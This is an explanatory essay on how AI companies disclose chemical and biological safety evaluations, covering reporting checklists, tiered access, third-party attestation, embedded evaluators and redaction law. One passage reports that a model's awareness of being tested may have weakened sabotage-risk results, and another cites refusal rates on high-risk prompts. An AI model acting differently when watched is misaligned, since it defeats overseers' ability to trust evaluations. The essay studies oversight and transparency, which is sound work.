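Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist, which all three had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. The companies had published these reports before the checklist existed. Two assessors usually scored each test separately and then settled their differences as a group. The companies could object before the scores became final.

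Counting partial credit, the three reports together met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that on any one test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. At best, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

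All three companies failed the same seven criteria. None printed a sample question, although OpenAI had published partly redacted ones in 2024. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, but readers could not tell whether it required recalling facts or planning a project. None of the companies fully described how it tried to draw out its model's abilities, so readers could not judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or weak elicitation. The companies may have left out those details because they were hazardous, commercially valuable, or both.

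The companies also failed to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. Information hazard is a weak reason for this omission, because a developer can say which scores would change its conclusion without revealing any test questions. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and ask them only to indicate in advance which results would raise the assessed risk. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how it would combine the results.

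### How an answer format changed a result

SecureBio found that o3 did better than its predecessor o1 on the virology test, although OpenAI's report on o3 gave both models the same score, 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list, whereas SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

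The recommended format is much harder. With five options, a guesser has a 1 in 5 chance of picking a single correct answer, but only a 1 in 32 chance of correctly marking every option as true or false. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, which would have hidden the difference between them. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

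OpenAI disclosed the format it used but did not warn readers that a harder format might show differences between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out, so the omission was hardly concealment. Still, a sentence about the format's limits would have changed how readers understood the result without helping an attacker.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out another harmless detail, how the model compared with human experts. It compared the model only with other Gemini models, so readers could tell only that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favored the model because the experts had taken that test in its harder format.

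### Can anyone check the claims?

Ho and Berg examined how eight companies tested their models for biological risk in June 2025 and concluded that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. They found no published information on whether four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had done any such testing. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since an alarming result may oblige them to add safeguards.

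Their main example came from Anthropic, which they thought had disclosed more than the others. In an uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so if scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether scores above 100% were possible.

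Anthropic had good reason to withhold the rubric, which is in effect an answer key, and Ho and Berg accept that some of the secrecy is justified. But that reason does not apply to the range of scores, which is just a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a public method for judging whether uplift exceeds a threshold. Companies that adopted such a method could keep their rubrics private and still show how they reached a decision.

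How much a company needs to publish also depends on what it claims. Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, despite their complaints about the evidence. A company that declares its model safe and releases it with fewer safeguards should have to publish more evidence, because it is asking for more trust.

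Other critics have faulted the quality of the research as well as its secrecy. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues judged that existing studies were often speculative or limited in their methods and transparency, and that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Models have improved greatly since then, so the second judgement is now less reliable than the first.

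An earlier dispute, on the forum LessWrong, concerned a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues, who asked hackathon participants to put malicious questions about a pandemic virus to an open-weight model and to a copy with its safeguards removed. The altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. Critics objected that no group had tried the same task with only a search engine. The comparison shows that removing safeguards matters, which was important to the paper's argument about releasing weights, but not how much the model adds to what people can find online. Publishing every transcript would not have fixed this, because the researchers never collected that evidence. The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both included internet-only groups.

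### Model reports in 2026

Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and their scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests. It sorts the automated biology tests by threat. One group concerns helping someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the other concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon but could not replace those experts.

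The policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that a test can rule in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card. This is sensible if no single test is decisive, but it may now be harder to say what would change the company's mind, and outsiders will find it harder to prove such an assessment wrong.

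OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has a dated log of changes, including a correction to health scores affected by a configuration error. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for its tests of whether users can trick the model into helping with biological and other harms. It also warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores with those in earlier reports, because the questions and grading change. A similar warning would have helped readers of the o3 report. But because the scores are generally not comparable, readers who want to follow progress over time depend on OpenAI to retest older models.

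Google DeepMind puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. For example, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers a framework whose four main risk areas include chemical and biological weapons. Splitting the evidence this way is better than not publishing it, but someone who reads only the model card can miss important information, so McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for details that appear in the document they are assessing.

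Outside testers now publish some results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. It responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts. Readers don't need to see the dangerous prompts to learn from these percentages that the model's safeguards lagged behind the best available.

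## Can outsiders check safety claims without seeing the hazardous details?

Readers of SecureBio's percentages have to trust that the prompts were correctly labeled dangerous or safe. An expert could check the labels by reading the prompts, so a tester might show hazardous details to a limited group instead of publishing them. Alternatively, an independent body could see everything and publish its conclusions.

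### Three circles of readers

Tiered access means sorting information by hazard and giving each tier to a different group of readers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, outlines a version for biology tests, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies. Under this version, information should reach a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard.

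| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, general methods, a redacted sample question, participants' background, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
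| 3 | People who need the information to act, such as the developer, the evaluator and security agencies | Exploitable weaknesses of a specific model, training data, private test sets |

A weakness can leave the third tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

The Forum wants full methods published for public benchmarks, but it would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them private. Its guidelines allow exceptions, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used a harmless virus, is a good one.

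Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed for the methods to be included in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing vaguer details, such as the hours spent or the fact that the model could use tools. This leaves out important information, because one simple trick can matter more than weeks of work. Developers could also report how much each round of elicitation raised the score. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the model can probably do better.

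A more basic objection is that developers decide which of their own secrets are hazardous, and they have commercial reasons to apply that label broadly. For example, the Forum cites both misuse and proprietary concerns for keeping training data private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on openness, and the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. But the companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Most of that information would be little help to someone making a weapon.

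### The Paraphrase Project

The Forum also doesn't explain how anyone joins a trusted network. A capable researcher who knows nobody at a large company may never get in. The Paraphrase Project, which began at Microsoft in late 2023, instead lets researchers apply.

Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for hazardous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that the software could not reliably detect dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with four DNA synthesis companies on a fix before publishing the result.

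Microsoft researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a new flaw secret until a patch is ready. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months and delayed publication until the patches were in wide use. They also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to publish. Some urged full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

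The researchers published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential. The material has several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. The arrangement provides for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. An endowment funds the arrangement in perpetuity. *Science* accepted the plan, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal.

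In the bird flu dispute of 2012, nobody had a workable way to send data only to the people who needed them. IBBIS now offers one, and approved outsiders can rerun the work instead of relying on someone else's verdict. Because of the endowment, IBBIS also doesn't have to ask the researchers for money every year. But the committee has to judge the intentions of strangers, and a good researcher without an institution may struggle to satisfy it. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many requests IBBIS has granted and refused, and why.

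The project also had an advantage over findings about downloadable models, because a relatively small number of companies could install the repair.

### What readers can infer from silence

For eight of the 18 categories in the Forum's tiers, the right tier may depend on the results. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if this would reveal a weakness in a particular model that could significantly increase biological risk.

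Some experts argue that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim, and the details are less hazardous if the model failed the test. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the overall level of risk. This approach is mostly sensible, though a grading rubric is hazardous even if the model failed.

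Readers who know the rule for withholding details can draw conclusions from an omission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and know that developers withhold details in 90% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, developers would withhold details for 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 24 of the 80 safe ones. A report without details therefore raises the probability of danger to 18 in 42, or about 43%. A report with details lowers it to 2 in 58, or about 3%.

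Hostile readers can do the same calculation, so an omission can create an attention hazard. A developer could prevent this by always withholding the same details, which would keep the estimate at 20%. But the public would lose the details of the 56 safe models it could otherwise examine.

### What an attestation should contain

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a different remedy, third-party attestation, in their STREAM checklist. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of its report, shows them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. Developers could do this wherever they reasonably believe that disclosure would harm the public interest, so they would still choose what to withhold.

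How much a third party's approval reassures readers depends on how readily that party objects. Suppose readers start with a 43% probability that a model is dangerous, and a strict reviewer would approve 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Its approval would lower that probability to about 14%. A friendly reviewer might write an identical statement, but if it would approve the same share of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, its approval would lower the probability only to 39%.

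A useful attestation therefore has to help readers judge the reviewer as well as the model. It should describe what the reviewer saw, what the company refused to show, whether the hidden details affect the conclusion, and where the reviewer disagrees with the company. Several reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, do much of this. These reviews concern misbehaving models and the use of AI to speed up AI research, but confidential evidence poses the same problem in those areas as in biology.

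METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said that several supporting claims were weak and that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

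METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. Sometimes one sentence of disclosure is enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

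In November 2026, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had particular reason to want to see it.

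Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. It would apply to almost any trade secret about building better models. When a UK House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give it the full report but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

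Even so, the public learned something from METR's review of the private documents. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

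### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers can vouch only for what they have had the access and time to examine, and with less access they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its replies, but learn little else about it. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information from the company. At the highest, they have comprehensive information and full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

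In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It had therefore started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. But it can require that certain sensitive findings be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

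OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access like an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
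| Publication | METR publishes, with no company veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

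Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the public might not learn of a danger until after a model's release. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly.

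*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that place another restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumors, but employees are often the best source on problems that nobody wrote down.

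Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz also thought the pilot fell short of the promise, though he welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had done it voluntarily.

None of the arrangements in the table is mainly about weapons. Anthropic works with SecureBio on biology, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

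### Can evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it is too close to the people it is supposed to check, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't automatically endorse the company's claims, but they don't address Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke its authority.

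Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

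Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could check the reasoning themselves, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She also wants to involve scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company employees from moving fast.

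Her proposal works better for evidence about how companies train and monitor their models than for evidence about biology, which may itself be hazardous. For a biological test, a second reviewer with the same access, chosen by someone other than the company, could do some of the checking. But each additional reviewer is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms for reviewers.

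### What the law lets developers redact

Legislators have begun to limit developers' discretion over what to withhold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they redacted and justify each redaction, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or conceals hazardous details. But developers don't have to routinely send the unredacted text to a regulator, so an official may never check the justification.

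The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter because, although it allowed similar redactions in public copies, the attorney general and state homeland security officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments modeled on California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

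Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may have to publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. They can remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full documents, except for any parts of the model reports that national security law requires companies to redact. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what access is appropriate. European officials can at least compare a company's public summary with the original, which the British committee could not do with METR's report.
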